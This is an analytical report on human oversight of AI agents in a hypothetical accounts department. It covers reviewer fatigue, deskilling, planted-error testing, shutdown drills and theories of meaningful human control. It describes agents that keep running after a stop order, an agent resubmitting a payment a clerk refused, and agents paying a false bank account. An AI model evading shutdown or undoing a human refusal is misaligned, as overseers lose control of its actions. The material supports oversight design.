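Colleagues' opinions are also part of a professional identity. In the experiment *The New Social Image* (2026), participants watched videos of a team lead in a meeting with a scripted AI system. When the system was incompetent, participants playing colleagues saw the lead as a capable figurehead managing its failings. If that holds in real offices, a clerk looks most useful when the agents perform badly, which is uncomfortable when the employer wants the agents to perform well.

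### A term spent checking

*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026), the closest study of people whose job is to check an AI system, followed only eight university tutors for three months. The tutors taught statistics classes and marked exercises as before, and also oversaw a learning assistant that 159 students used. Each week they read at least five of its conversations and wrote comments on how it should have behaved. The researchers sat in on weekly meetings, ran two workshops and gave out four questionnaires.

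The tutors found the workload manageable and had enough freedom in how they did the work. They complained that it was repetitive, that they couldn't see whether their comments changed anything, and that they had little contact with students. One called it "time-consuming for the wrong reasons", but another described correcting the assistant as "a dopamine hit". In terms of self-determination theory, the job met their need for autonomy but largely did not meet their needs for competence and connection.

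In week nine the researchers changed the software so that tutors could choose which conversations to review, share odd ones with each other and send messages to students. They also used the tutors' comments to rewrite the assistant's instructions. Choosing conversations made the work more interesting, and sharing them created some sense of community. Seven of the eight tutors rated their mastery higher afterwards. But seven also rated their connection with others the same or lower, perhaps because a little contact had made them notice how little they had.

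The people overseeing the assistant still doubted that their comments mattered, and for most of the term they were right. The comments changed the assistant only once, because the lecturer wanted to be sure of their quality before exposing students to the results. Faas and colleagues conclude that no screen design can make up for this, because the missing sense of impact comes from how the oversight works.

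With eight participants, the questionnaires can't support any statistical conclusion, and another group of tutors might have reacted differently. The tutors also still had their classes, so the lack of contact would presumably be harder to bear for a clerk whose whole day consists of approvals.

The clerk is better off in one respect, since a refusal stops a payment at once. But if somebody else calls the supplier and closes the case, the clerk sees only that the request has disappeared, and may never find out whether the payment was fraudulent. The company could show the outcome of each refusal on the clerk's screen at almost no cost. That would address the tutors' main complaint and also teach the clerk something about fraud.

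### More work and tired supervisors

AI can increase the amount of work people do as well as change the kind. Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye, of the University of California, Berkeley, studied an American technology firm of about 200 people from April to December 2025. They observed its offices two days a week, followed its internal messages and held more than 40 interviews. The American Association for Physician Leadership reprinted their account, which first appeared in *Harvard Business Review*, as *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*.

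The firm offered AI tools without requiring anyone to use them. Staff worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and let work spread into lunch breaks and evenings. Some sent a "quick last prompt" before leaving their desks so the AI could work while they were away. Others ran several agents at once and kept switching between them to check the results. One engineer had expected to save time and work less, but found that "you just work the same amount or even more". In the university's own report, Counts attributes the change to what people now felt able and willing to take on.

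The study is good evidence of how extra work builds up, because the researchers observed it in person. It is weaker evidence of what the extra work does to people, because it had no comparison firm and did not measure fatigue or burnout. Ranganathan and Ye write that a growing workload "can" lead to exhaustion and poorer decisions, but a later column in The Straits Times said the surge in productivity "came with" these effects. In a note on the study, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that AI's boost to his own productivity was exhausting, an effect he had noticed before he read about it.

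In a larger survey, researchers from Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and the University of California, Riverside, asked 1,488 full-time American workers about "brain fry", which they define as mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI "beyond one's cognitive capacity". According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026), 14% of those who used AI said they had experienced it at some time. People who used several tools or supervised several agents were most at risk. ITPro's *Concerns are mounting over the cognitive impact of AI* adds that people described a buzzing feeling, mental fog and headaches.

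The 14% figure is not negligible, but it counts anyone who had ever had the experience, even once. The link with supervising agents is a correlation, and people with several agents may have had more demanding jobs to begin with. BCG also earns money by advising companies on AI, although a finding that AI tires people out does not obviously help it sell that advice. The rate was 26% in marketing, 18% in software and about 9% among managers and leaders, so the people who decide how many agents each employee should supervise are among the least likely to have felt the effects.

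Staff who oversee agents can have too little to do, like a clerk whose attention slips at a quiet screen, or too much, like someone who supervises six agents on six different jobs. A company that gives underused staff more agents to supervise could easily overload them.

### Taking orders from an agent

Workday, which sells personnel software, surveyed 3,000 people in 2025. ASIS International's *You're Not My Real Boss! Workers Balk at AI Agent Managers* reports that 75% of them were comfortable working alongside AI agents, but only 30% would be comfortable taking orders from one. Only 24% were comfortable with agents operating without direct human oversight.

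Workday sells tools for managing staff and agents together, so it has a commercial interest in finding that people are willing to work with agents but anxious for human control. The respondents were "business leaders", who direct others more than they are directed. They were asked how comfortable they were with an idea, rather than how they felt after a period of working under an agent's direction.

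In the same survey, 80% thought agents could help their organisation with scheduling and the best use of labour. A schedule tells employees what to do, so an agent that sets one is in effect giving orders. If agents decide which requests reach an accounts clerk, in what sequence and with what deadline, they already direct most of the clerk's day, even if the clerk never agreed to work for an agent.

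According to self-determination theory, the remedy would be to give staff back some choice. The clerk could pick the next request from the queue, or swap an hour of approvals for an hour of phoning suppliers. The tutors valued this kind of control when they could choose their conversations. No long-term study of office staff directed by an agent is available to confirm that more choice would be enough.

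### Staff who gain

Some people do better work with AI and prefer it. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied about 5,000 customer support staff at a firm that introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant suggested replies, which staff could use or ignore. Staff with the assistant resolved about 14% more issues an hour on average, and Ranjit and colleagues put the gain for less experienced workers at about 35%. New staff were also less likely to leave, and customers became more polite to staff.

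The design left people with everything self-determination theory says they need. They decided what to send, got visibly better at the job, and still talked to customers all day. The result is therefore good evidence for assistance but much weaker evidence for delegation, where the agent answers the customer and the employee checks a sample afterwards.

The Berkeley study comes closer to delegation. Product managers and designers there began to write code, using AI to make up for what they didn't know, and many found this empowering. But engineers had to coach them and finish their half-completed work, often informally and on top of their own jobs.

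Attitude may matter too. In a survey of 312 employees, Sun and Li found that those who saw new technology as a challenge did more to shape their own careers. This is again a correlation, and people with good prospects can more easily see new technology as a challenge rather than a threat.

At the invoice company, the clerks most likely to benefit are those who dislike data entry and would rather investigate suspicious suppliers. They will benefit only if the company gives them time to do it. The new arrangement frees a third of the three reviewers' hours, which adds up to one full-time job, and a manager looking for savings will see another salary to cut.

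### Whether frightened people speak up

Clerks who feel insecure about their jobs might challenge an agent either less or more often than clerks who feel secure. There are reasonable arguments for both, but nobody appears to have tested either on staff who supervise agents.

Research on employee silence suggests that staff who feel replaced may speak up less. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 employees, of whom 85% had at some time felt unable to raise a concern with a boss. Most often, they feared being seen as complainers or troublemakers. Job insecurity seems to add to the silence. Probst, Barbaranelli and Petitta (2013) surveyed workers in the United States and Italy and found that those who felt less secure left more of their accidents at work unreported. That is a correlation, but in an earlier experiment by Tahira Probst,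 *Layoffs and Tradeoffs* (2002), students in a simulated organisation who faced the threat of a layoff produced more, broke more safety rules and did poorer work.

If accounts clerks behave like Probst's students, they will approve faster and read less when job cuts are announced, to show that they deserve to stay. Reviewers respond to a growing queue in the same way. Cynicism might also have this effect, since people who doubt that their work contributes anything have little reason to do it carefully.

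The case for "more" is that clerks who fear replacement have good reason to look for the machine's errors, since each one they catch is an argument for keeping them. People also tend to lose trust in a machine once they have seen it fail. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) describes earlier experiments by the same researchers, in which people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes preferred human forecasts, even after seeing that the algorithm was more accurate. The librarians who dismissed internet search reacted similarly, and they had more at stake.

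A clerk with this motive would not necessarily be a better overseer. A clerk who refused good payments as well as doubtful ones would catch more frauds, but would also annoy suppliers, and managers would learn to discount the clerk's objections.

Both arguments could be true of the same person, because there are two kinds of challenge. Refusing one payment is a routine matter between the clerk and the software, while stopping the whole workflow is public and embarrasses whoever bought the agents. The research on silence concerns the second kind, where the person fears a human boss. Insecurity probably makes people readier to grumble about an agent and slower to stop it, though this is a guess that needs a trial. Protection from punishment would then help with honest false alarms, but it would not help a clerk who fears losing the job anyway in the next round of cuts.

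### A small power to adjust

Giving people some control over a machine makes them much more willing to use it. Dietvorst and colleagues asked 288 people to predict how well 20 school pupils had done in a mathematics test, with a bonus for accuracy. They could rely on their own judgement or on a statistical model, which was wrong by 17.5 percentile points on average. Of those who had to accept the model's forecasts unchanged, 32% chose the model, compared with 76% of those who could adjust each forecast by up to 10 points and 73% of those who could overrule it completely on half the pupils.

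A second experiment, with 816 people online, varied how much they could change the model's forecasts. Of those who could not change them at all, 47% chose to use the model, compared with 71% of those who could change them by up to 10 points, 71% of those limited to 5 points and 68% of those limited to 2. The last three figures did not differ significantly, so people wanted some control but hardly cared how much. People with some control also made smaller errors and earned more, because they used the model more often and it forecast better than they did. In a third experiment, people were happier with the process when they could adjust the forecasts.

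These are experiments with large effects, so they show more than correlation. But they only concern forecasts. The participants had no job at stake and no agent acting for them, and the researchers measured whether they would accept a model, not whether they would catch its worst mistakes.

The obvious lesson for a company introducing agents is to let staff change things, but the finding about 2 points also points to a risk. If a token adjustment satisfies people almost as well as a real one, a company could give its clerks a slider for the tone of supplier emails and raise their satisfaction without giving them any more power over payments. This could happen even if clerks and managers were all honest, since a staff survey would show that satisfaction had risen.

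A small adjustment improved the forecasts because the model's errors were mostly moderate and people's own were worse. It would not fix a payment to a false account, because a clerk who could change an £18,000 payment by only 2% would still send the criminal at least £17,640.

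## Keeping and testing the ability to take over

A clerk with full control over an £18,000 payment still has to know how to make it without the agents. After a year of approving requests, the clerk may have forgotten how, and no one could tell from the approvals, because clicking "approve" takes far less skill than doing the job. Research on whether people lose skills when machines do the work comes mainly from medicine, aviation and programming, and its results are mixed.

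### Endoscopists on days without AI

Doctors use colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel, to find adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced software that marks possible growths on the doctor's screen. Their doctors then worked with it on some days and without it on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without AI in the three months after.

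The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before, and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. The 95% interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and on average they had nearly 28 years' experience. Fortune (2025) reports that Romańczyk was surprised by the result and suspected that doctors had come to rely too much on the AI.

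Something other than AI might have caused the drop, since the study did not randomly assign doctors to use the software or avoid it. The later patients were slightly younger and more of them were men. The decline remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but the patients may have differed in other ways. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking, which could affect how much they found. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed. A review of AI and clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found no other direct evidence that doctors lose skills this way.

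A Norwegian trial has since found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it and after they stopped using it. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%. Neither change was statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

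The two results may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary. That would reassure a clinic that gives up its software more than an accounts department in an emergency. A clerk who takes over in the afternoon was relying on the agents that morning, which is closer to the Polish doctors' situation. A dip of a week or two might also not show in the Norwegian figures, which average about 170 later examinations for each experienced doctor.

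### Pilots who rarely fly by hand

Airline pilots have used autopilots for decades, and researchers can safely test the pilots' skills in simulators. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could mostly still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks of manual flight, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. Those whose minds wandered more while the automation was on tended to do worse at these tasks.

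Physical skill can fade too. For *Flying the Needles* (2016), Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann had 126 airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings than short-haul pilots, flew less precisely. Recent practice seemed to matter more than total experience. However, the researchers did not assign pilots to routes, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Casner's study had only 16 pilots, too few to settle much by itself.

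If accounts work is similar, a clerk will probably remember how to enter a payment but may struggle to decide which of 19 invoices to pay first, or work out why a supplier's statement doesn't match the ledger. Practising by entering payments from a prepared list would then maintain the wrong skill.

### Learning a skill with an assistant

The effect of AI on learning new skills is separate from its effect on skills people already have. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a trial from Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a set of programming tools none of them had used. Half, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

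The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point test. Anthropic's summary gives the averages as 50% with the assistant and 67% without, a slightly wider gap. The difference was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a supervisor most needs. People without the assistant encountered more errors during the tasks, a median of three compared with one, and had to fix them themselves. The assistant did not save a significant amount of time on average.

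Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Four participants who had it write all the code averaged 39%, and four who kept asking it to find or check for errors averaged 24%. Seven who asked only about concepts averaged 65%. But these groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so the best learners may have preferred to ask about concepts.

The trial lasted about an hour, used a chatbot and tested participants immediately afterwards. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to have a larger effect because agents need even less from the user, but the trial did not test this. Most participants were also not beginners, since over half had been coding for at least seven years.

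Other trials have produced mixed results on the overall effect. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students who studied with an AI assistant did better on a later test without it. They learned about a quarter more than a study session normally taught, and a smaller gain remained a week later. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), which compares such trials, notes that the gains went mainly to students who asked for explanations, while those who had the assistant write text lost their gains when they stopped using it. It also describes trials with 1,222 participants in which AI help improved immediate results but harmed later unaided work, mostly among people who asked for solutions instead of hints.

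In the trials, people fairly consistently learned more when they asked for an explanation than when they asked for the finished work. This is awkward for companies, because they use agents to get finished work.

Judging people's skill by how well they do with help is also risky. In a study of logic puzzles, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people consistently did better with AI than they did afterwards without it. When they later worked alone, those who had asked for help solved 3.42 items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. Weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask, so the gap doesn't show how much harm the help did. Even so, to find out whether a clerk can take over, a manager has to test the clerk without the agents.

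### The paradox of supervision

People who supervise an agent need the skills they stop practising when they delegate to it. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) calls this the "paradox of supervision". Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, interviewed 53 of them and analysed 200,000 records of their work with Claude Code.

Several staff worried about losing skills. One said that fixing a difficult fault by hand used to involve reading a lot of code that turned out to be irrelevant but taught them how the system worked, whereas Claude now goes straight to the problem. Another worried less about their own abilities than about whether they could keep using AI safely. More than half of those surveyed said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work, so most still had to check a lot of what Claude did.

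Others were unconcerned. One admitted that their skills were fading but thought they "could come back if they ever needed to". The Norwegian trial makes that more plausible. Another doubted that anyone would go back to coding as it was before AI. Programmers have similarly stopped managing a computer's memory by hand, and few miss it.

The comparison with older programming tools is reasonable only if the automated layer works without supervision. Programmers can ignore memory management because the software that handles it almost never makes a mistake they have to spot. An accounts department can't rely on its automation in the same way if it still needs a clerk to check for false account numbers.

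The survey suggests that worry about losing skills is common among people who know the technology well. It can't show that anyone's skills declined, because Anthropic asked staff for their impressions rather than testing them. The answers were not anonymous, and staff with strong opinions about Claude may have been more likely to reply.

### Who will supervise later

New recruits at the invoice company may only ever see the strange invoices that the agents pass on. The company could therefore run short of capable reviewers when the present three retire, and it might not notice the problem for ten years.

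One senior engineer at Anthropic said they could judge Claude's work because they had learned to program "the hard way", and that a beginner would need deliberate effort to do the same. Another was sad that junior colleagues asked them fewer questions, though the juniors got better answers and learned faster.

The evidence from medicine is more encouraging. The less experienced Norwegian doctors found more growths while they had the software and were no worse afterwards. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reported in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that trainees who learned with such software later did better than those who learned without it, although the study covered only six doctors. In both studies, the doctors still did the whole examination themselves, and the software only pointed out possible growths. A junior clerk who approves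 payments that an agent has already prepared has much less to learn from.

Reviewers may not need to be experts. In Anthropic's analysis of 400,000 Claude Code sessions, most of the benefit of expertise came from moving beyond the novice level. When sessions ran into trouble, novices achieved at least part of what they wanted 60% of the time, compared with about 80% for intermediate to expert users. Novices also abandoned 19% of these sessions without producing any code, compared with 5 to 7% for the others. If accounts work is similar, the company needs to give recruits a working knowledge of the job, which might take months rather than years.

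It would be sensible for recruits to process invoices by hand for their first six months and use an agent only for explanations, such as why a supplier might issue a credit note. They could then compare their decisions with the agents' and discuss the differences with a senior clerk. This would be expensive, because the company would be paying someone to do slowly what it can already do quickly, and a rival could hire the recruit away after the training. Each company therefore has a reason to leave the training to others, so there will probably be too few reviewers unless employers share the cost.

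### Manual days, rotation and simulated failures

Some Anthropic engineers deliberately practise without AI. One occasionally works on a problem without Claude, even when sure that Claude could solve it, to stay sharp. A company can't rely on people to do this when they are busy, so it needs to schedule practice. Under American aviation rules, an airline can't normally use a pilot who hasn't made three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft in the previous 90 days. The invoice company could likewise require each reviewer to have processed, say, 50 invoices by hand in the last three months.

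Processing a daily batch by hand keeps individual clerks in practice, but only a manual day, with all the agents off, tests the whole department. Suppose a clerk can process eight invoices an hour without agents. Three clerks would process 192 in an eight-hour day, while the agents make several hundred payments in the same time. The company would then have to decide which suppliers to pay first, and it is much better to decide that in advance. A manual day will also reveal small, overlooked problems, such as an expired bank login.

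Staff should rotate through these tasks. If one experienced person handles every manual day, the company will get excellent results only while that person is available.

Practising with failures teaches staff to check an agent's advice, which ordinary manual work doesn't. In 2008, Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey published an experiment with a simulated process plant and an automated aid for diagnosing faults. Some participants were only told that the aid could fail, while others experienced failures during training. The second group later checked the aid's advice more thoroughly, though still not completely. A warning in the staff handbook is therefore probably a weak substitute for practice with an agent that makes mistakes.

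The invoice company could run such a morning on a copy of its systems, with no connection to the bank. A trainer would stop the agents halfway through a batch, leave one payment sent but not recorded, and ask a clerk to finish the work. The failure should be different each time so that staff don't just memorise the answer to one exercise.

### The stand-down drill

A manual day shows that people can work without the agents, but not that the agents have stopped. Homeland Security Newswire's opinion piece *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a stand-down drill, in which an organisation orders its agents to stop, then checks that they have lost access to its systems and are inactive. Its main point is sound. It recommends running the drill while agents are working as a team, because testing them one at a time can miss what they do together, as the attack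 on Hugging Face showed.

The invoice company's drill would follow its normal stopping sequence and add a check for anything still running afterwards. It might go like this.

1. Before the drill, an administrator lists all fifty agents, any agents they have started, and every scheduled job. The administrator also plants a few harmless tasks, such as an email to the company's own address at six the next morning.
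2. A clerk gives the order to stop during a busy hour, when agents are handing work to each other.
3. Someone outside the project tries each agent's credentials at the supplier file, the email system and the bank. Every attempt should fail.
4. The same person watches the logs of those outside systems until all the planted tasks should have run. An email at six in the morning means that a job is still alive.
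5. The department records how long each agent took to stop and what was left over.

The check needs more than the harness's screen, which may show "stopped" when only the main loop has halted. The bank's record of attempted logins is better evidence. If one of the 50 agents is still running, the drill has failed, because one agent can send many payments overnight.

One successful drill is also weak evidence. If a stop failed one time in four, the company would still have about a 6% chance of ten successes in a row. Even after thirty drills without a failure, it couldn't rule out a failure rate of about 9% with 95% confidence. These figures hold only if the drills are alike and independent, but a new tool or a new type of agent can break a stop that worked last month. It therefore makes sense to repeat the drill after every such change, with different staff in charge.

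### Why an acceptance rate proves little

Testing reviewers is harder than testing a stop control, because they appear to be working whether or not they read the requests. Suppose 70 of 1,000 requests are bad, and a reviewer approves 93% of the total, the rate that Anthropic first reported for Claude Code's users. A perfect reviewer refuses the 70 bad requests. A reviewer who refuses 70 at random has the same approval rate but catches only about five of the bad requests, letting the other 65 through and refusing 65 good ones.

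The reason is that three separate things determine the share of requests a reviewer refuses:

share refused = b × c + (1 − b) × w

The total share of requests refused is b × c + (1 − b) × w, where b is the share of requests that are bad, c is the share of bad requests the reviewer catches, and w is the share of good requests the reviewer wrongly refuses. For the perfect reviewer, the total is 0.07 × 1 + 0.93 × 0 = 0.07. For the random one, it is 0.07 × 0.07 + 0.93 × 0.07, which is also 0.07. A company that knows only the total can't work out how many of the bad requests the reviewer catches, which is what it pays the reviewer to do.

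### Planted errors

The company can measure c by planting bad requests and counting how many the reviewers refuse. Anthropic's August study did this when it showed testers a dangerous command that would never run. If the invoice company plants 60 false changes of bank details, the perfect reviewer will catch all 60 and the random one will catch about four.

Most reviewers will be somewhere in between. If they catch 48 of the 60, the estimate is 80%, but luck affects which errors a reviewer happens to notice. A standard method, the Wilson interval, gives a range for the true rate:

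[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.8, n = 60 and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the range is about 68 to 88%. The company can be fairly sure that its reviewers catch more than half of such errors, but not that they catch three-quarters. It would learn very little from a smaller test. If reviewers caught eight out of ten planted errors, the rate would also be 80%, but the range would be 49 to 94%. Narrowing the range to about five points either side would require nearly 250 planted errors.

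Managers should be careful when comparing individuals. If one clerk catches 48 out of 60 and another catches 42, the difference could easily be due to chance, and a bonus for the first clerk would partly reward luck.

Collecting 60 results is practical. The reviewers receive 40 requests an hour, or 1,600 in a 40-hour week. Planting one error in every hundred requests would give 16 results a week, so the team would reach 60 in under four weeks and spend about 48 minutes a week reviewing the planted errors. Reaching 60 for each of the three reviewers would take about eleven weeks. If the company relied on real frauds, at one a week, it would need more than a year to see 60, and it might never hear about the ones it missed.

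The accuracy of the estimate depends on how closely the planted errors resemble real ones. If they always use an account in the same country, reviewers will learn to look for that country. The best source is past frauds and near misses with the details changed. The company should also sort the results by type of error, because reviewers who catch 80% overall might catch every false account at a foreign bank and miss every one at a British bank.

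Planting errors also changes the catch rate it is meant to measure, because people miss fewer errors when errors are more common. With 16 planted frauds a week alongside the real one, about one request in a hundred is fraudulent, instead of one in 1,600. If a department plants errors for a month and then stops, the measured rate is therefore probably higher than its reviewers' catch rate afterwards. A department that keeps planting errors gets a more accurate figure and more attentive reviewers.

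A planted error must never take effect, so the harness has to block the change even if the reviewer approves it, through a control that doesn't depend on the reviewer's decision. The harness should also reveal the test as soon as the clerk chooses to telephone the supplier. Otherwise, a clerk who does the right thing will question the supplier about an invoice that doesn't exist.

### The precedent from airport screening

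Airports have used planted errors for decades. A system called threat image projection inserts a stored picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. The machine displays a message revealing the test immediately after the screener reports the picture, or once the screener has missed it. The screener then looks at the bag again without the false image, since the bag could still contain something dangerous.

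The system gives screeners practice at spotting things they might otherwise never see, and feedback within seconds. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2004 that airports had switched it off after the attacks of September 2001 because of concern that false images would cause delays and panic. The authorities began restoring it in 2003, with a much larger library of images.

Good results on planted images don't prove that a whole checkpoint works. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover testers from the Department of Homeland Security had got mock weapons and explosives past American airport staff in 67 of 70 attempts. The testers carried some of the items on their bodies, so those items didn't go through an X-ray machine. The invoice company will miss similar failures if it tests only requests that reach the reviewers. In the Leeds incident, an allow rule let the false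 account numbers through without review. An occasional false invoice sent from outside, by ordinary post, would test the rules, the agents and the reviewers together.

### Four measures and how they go wrong

A small department could use four numbers to track its ability to override AI agents. Each can mislead, especially once people know their manager is watching it.

| Measure | How people can game it | How it can harm trust |
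|---|---|---|
| Time to full stop: from the first sign of trouble until the last agent has lost access and stopped acting | Start the clock when the clerk presses the button, or hold drills only on quiet days | Staff who have had too many surprise drills may assume that a real emergency is another one |
| Planted errors caught: the share that reviewers refuse | Plant easy errors, warn colleagues, or refuse nearly everything | Reviewers may feel that the company is trying to trick them |
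| Wrong refusals: the share of good requests that reviewers refuse | Approve anything doubtful, or record a refusal as a "query" | An honest mistake may start to look like an offence |
| Time to resume by hand: from the stop until clerks are making correct payments at a set rate | Choose the simplest invoices, or keep the best clerk on standby | A slow result may become an argument for getting rid of the clerks |

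Planted errors caught and wrong refusals should be assessed together, because a clerk could catch all 60 planted errors by refusing every payment, or avoid wrong refusals by approving every payment. The company also has to find out which refusals were wrong. A colleague can check a random sample of them later without knowing who made each decision. Holding a payment for ten minutes to telephone the supplier shouldn't count against the clerk, even if the payment turns out to be genuine.

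Much of the harm to trust comes from how managers use the results. Staff should know that the company plants errors, though not when, and should learn straight away whether they caught one. Publishing only team results and using individual scores only for training would remove most of the reason to cheat. If the scores decided who lost their job in the next round of cuts, clerks would warn each other about every planted invoice, and the company could no longer tell from the catch rate whether they were able to spot errors themselves.

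The person responsible for the agents should not run the tests. A manager who has promised the board that the agents will be safe has an incentive to plant easy errors and schedule drills for quiet periods.

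## What makes a human the final judge

A clerk who catches 48 of 60 planted errors is clearly reading the requests, but may still not make the final decision on them. Suppose the clerk refuses a payment of £18,000 because the account number looks wrong. An agent then resubmits the payment under a new reference, a colleague approves it, and the money goes to the wrong account despite the clerk's refusal.

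The final judge is the person whose judgement settles what happens when they and the machine disagree. Their decision is final only if the harness carries it out and no agent, timeout or second request can quietly undo it. The decision must also be their own, because a clerk who approves whatever the agent recommends has no effect on the outcome.

### Power, knowledge, self-control and intentions

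Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, asked when a person who supervises an AI system actually reduces risk. They concluded that the person needs all of the following:

- causal power, meaning that they can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects;
- epistemic access, meaning that they know enough about the situation, including what might go wrong and which action would prevent it;
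- self-control, meaning that they can choose any available course of action and follow it through;
- fitting intentions, meaning that they want to do the job properly.

A person does not have causal power if their only options are what Sterz and colleagues call "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work or an objection that the organisation ignores by default. An unattractive option can still be real. A worker who can halt a whole production line has causal power, even if using it would cause a lot of trouble.

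Self-control covers more than willpower. A person lacks it if their job is so dull that a normal person's mind would wander. Intentions can also fail without malice. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a manager who has to prevent unfair rejections of job applicants and also invite only the best candidates to interview. These duties conflict when the software unfairly marks someone down.

Intentions may also weaken as agents improve. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, the researcher Gérard Cachon points out that careful inspection seldom finds anything when the AI is usually right, so employees put less effort into it and employers have to pay more to keep them careful. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that more satisfying work could help, though this is an untested proposal for designers.

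Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much is enough in a given setting. That is reasonable in a general theory, but it lets a company declare that its own reviewers have enough knowledge and power.

### Control by people who are not in the loop

A rival account starts from the system instead of the supervisor. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) wanted to define "meaningful human control", a phrase that diplomats and campaigners were using about autonomous weapons. They adapted a philosophical theory of when people are responsible for their actions and arrived at two conditions for it, tracking and tracing.

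Tracking requires the system to respond to the human reasons that matter in the circumstances, and to change its behaviour when those reasons or the facts change. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from those of huskies by checking for snow in the background. It worked well until somebody showed it a husky in the snow. The invoice company's agents made a similar mistake when they changed the Leeds supplier's bank details. They responded to a number printed on an invoice rather than to whether the supplier had asked for the change.

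Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. If a vendor's engineers know an agent's limits but think its use is the customer's business, and the customer's finance director accepts responsibility but overestimates the agent, none of them meets both conditions.

On this account, a person can be in control without approving anything at the time. Someone whose task is "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on" is present but not in control, a description that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take from earlier writers on weapons. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* distinguishes tracking from engineers' usual idea of control, which concerns how an operator's actions affect a machine. Tracking concerns how closely the machine's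 behaviour follows its controllers' reasons and goals.

A system can be under meaningful human control and still do wrong, because the people it follows may have bad aims. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) raises another problem for the account, which is that reasons don't always favour one action. If the company can pay only one invoice today, it might choose a small haulier who badly needs the money or a large supplier who offers a £400 discount. Even if an agent tracked every relevant reason perfectly, those reasons might not settle which to pay. It would be sensible to leave such choices to a person, who can at least explain the decision to the supplier who has to wait.

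### A reviewer with eleven seconds per case

Suppose a larger company gives an invoice reviewer eleven seconds per case, or about 327 cases an hour. The reviewer can read the supplier's name, compare two account numbers and click, but has no time to open a contract or telephone anyone.

The reviewer has causal power if the "refuse" button works. But if each refusal requires a two-minute report, one refusal uses up the time for eleven other cases. Sterz and colleagues warn that people who must justify an override in writing may let a doubtful output pass. The reviewer's lack of knowledge is a bigger problem, because they can't find out whether the supplier changed banks. Their self-control probably won't last, since approval fatigue could set in within ten minutes at that pace.

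This reviewer does not meet Sterz and colleagues' standard for an effective overseer. They also hold that power, knowledge and self-control make a person morally responsible, so the reviewer isn't to blame for a fraud that only a telephone call would have exposed, though whoever set the eleven-second limit may well be.

On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, the company could be in control whatever the reviewer does. If the agents reliably leave unverified account numbers alone, and the finance director knows where they tend to fail, tracking and tracing may both hold. If the director counts on the reviewer to catch the agents' mistakes, while the reviewer assumes that the agents have checked, then probably nobody is in control, and hiring ten more reviewers with eleven seconds each wouldn't change that.

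*Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* notes that writers on weapons similarly object that rules requiring only an operator somewhere in the chain are too loose. They argue that operators have little time and partial information, and that the way a system presents that information can bias them.

Eleven seconds can be enough to answer a narrow question. If a colleague has already phoned the supplier and written down the correct number, the reviewer can check that the two numbers match. The reviewer is then the final judge of that match, but the colleague has already judged whether the change is genuine.

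### Where should people decide?

Those who think a token reviewer is useless still disagree about what people should do instead. Some think a person must decide each serious case. Others think people should set the rules and handle exceptions, or supervise agents through other machines.

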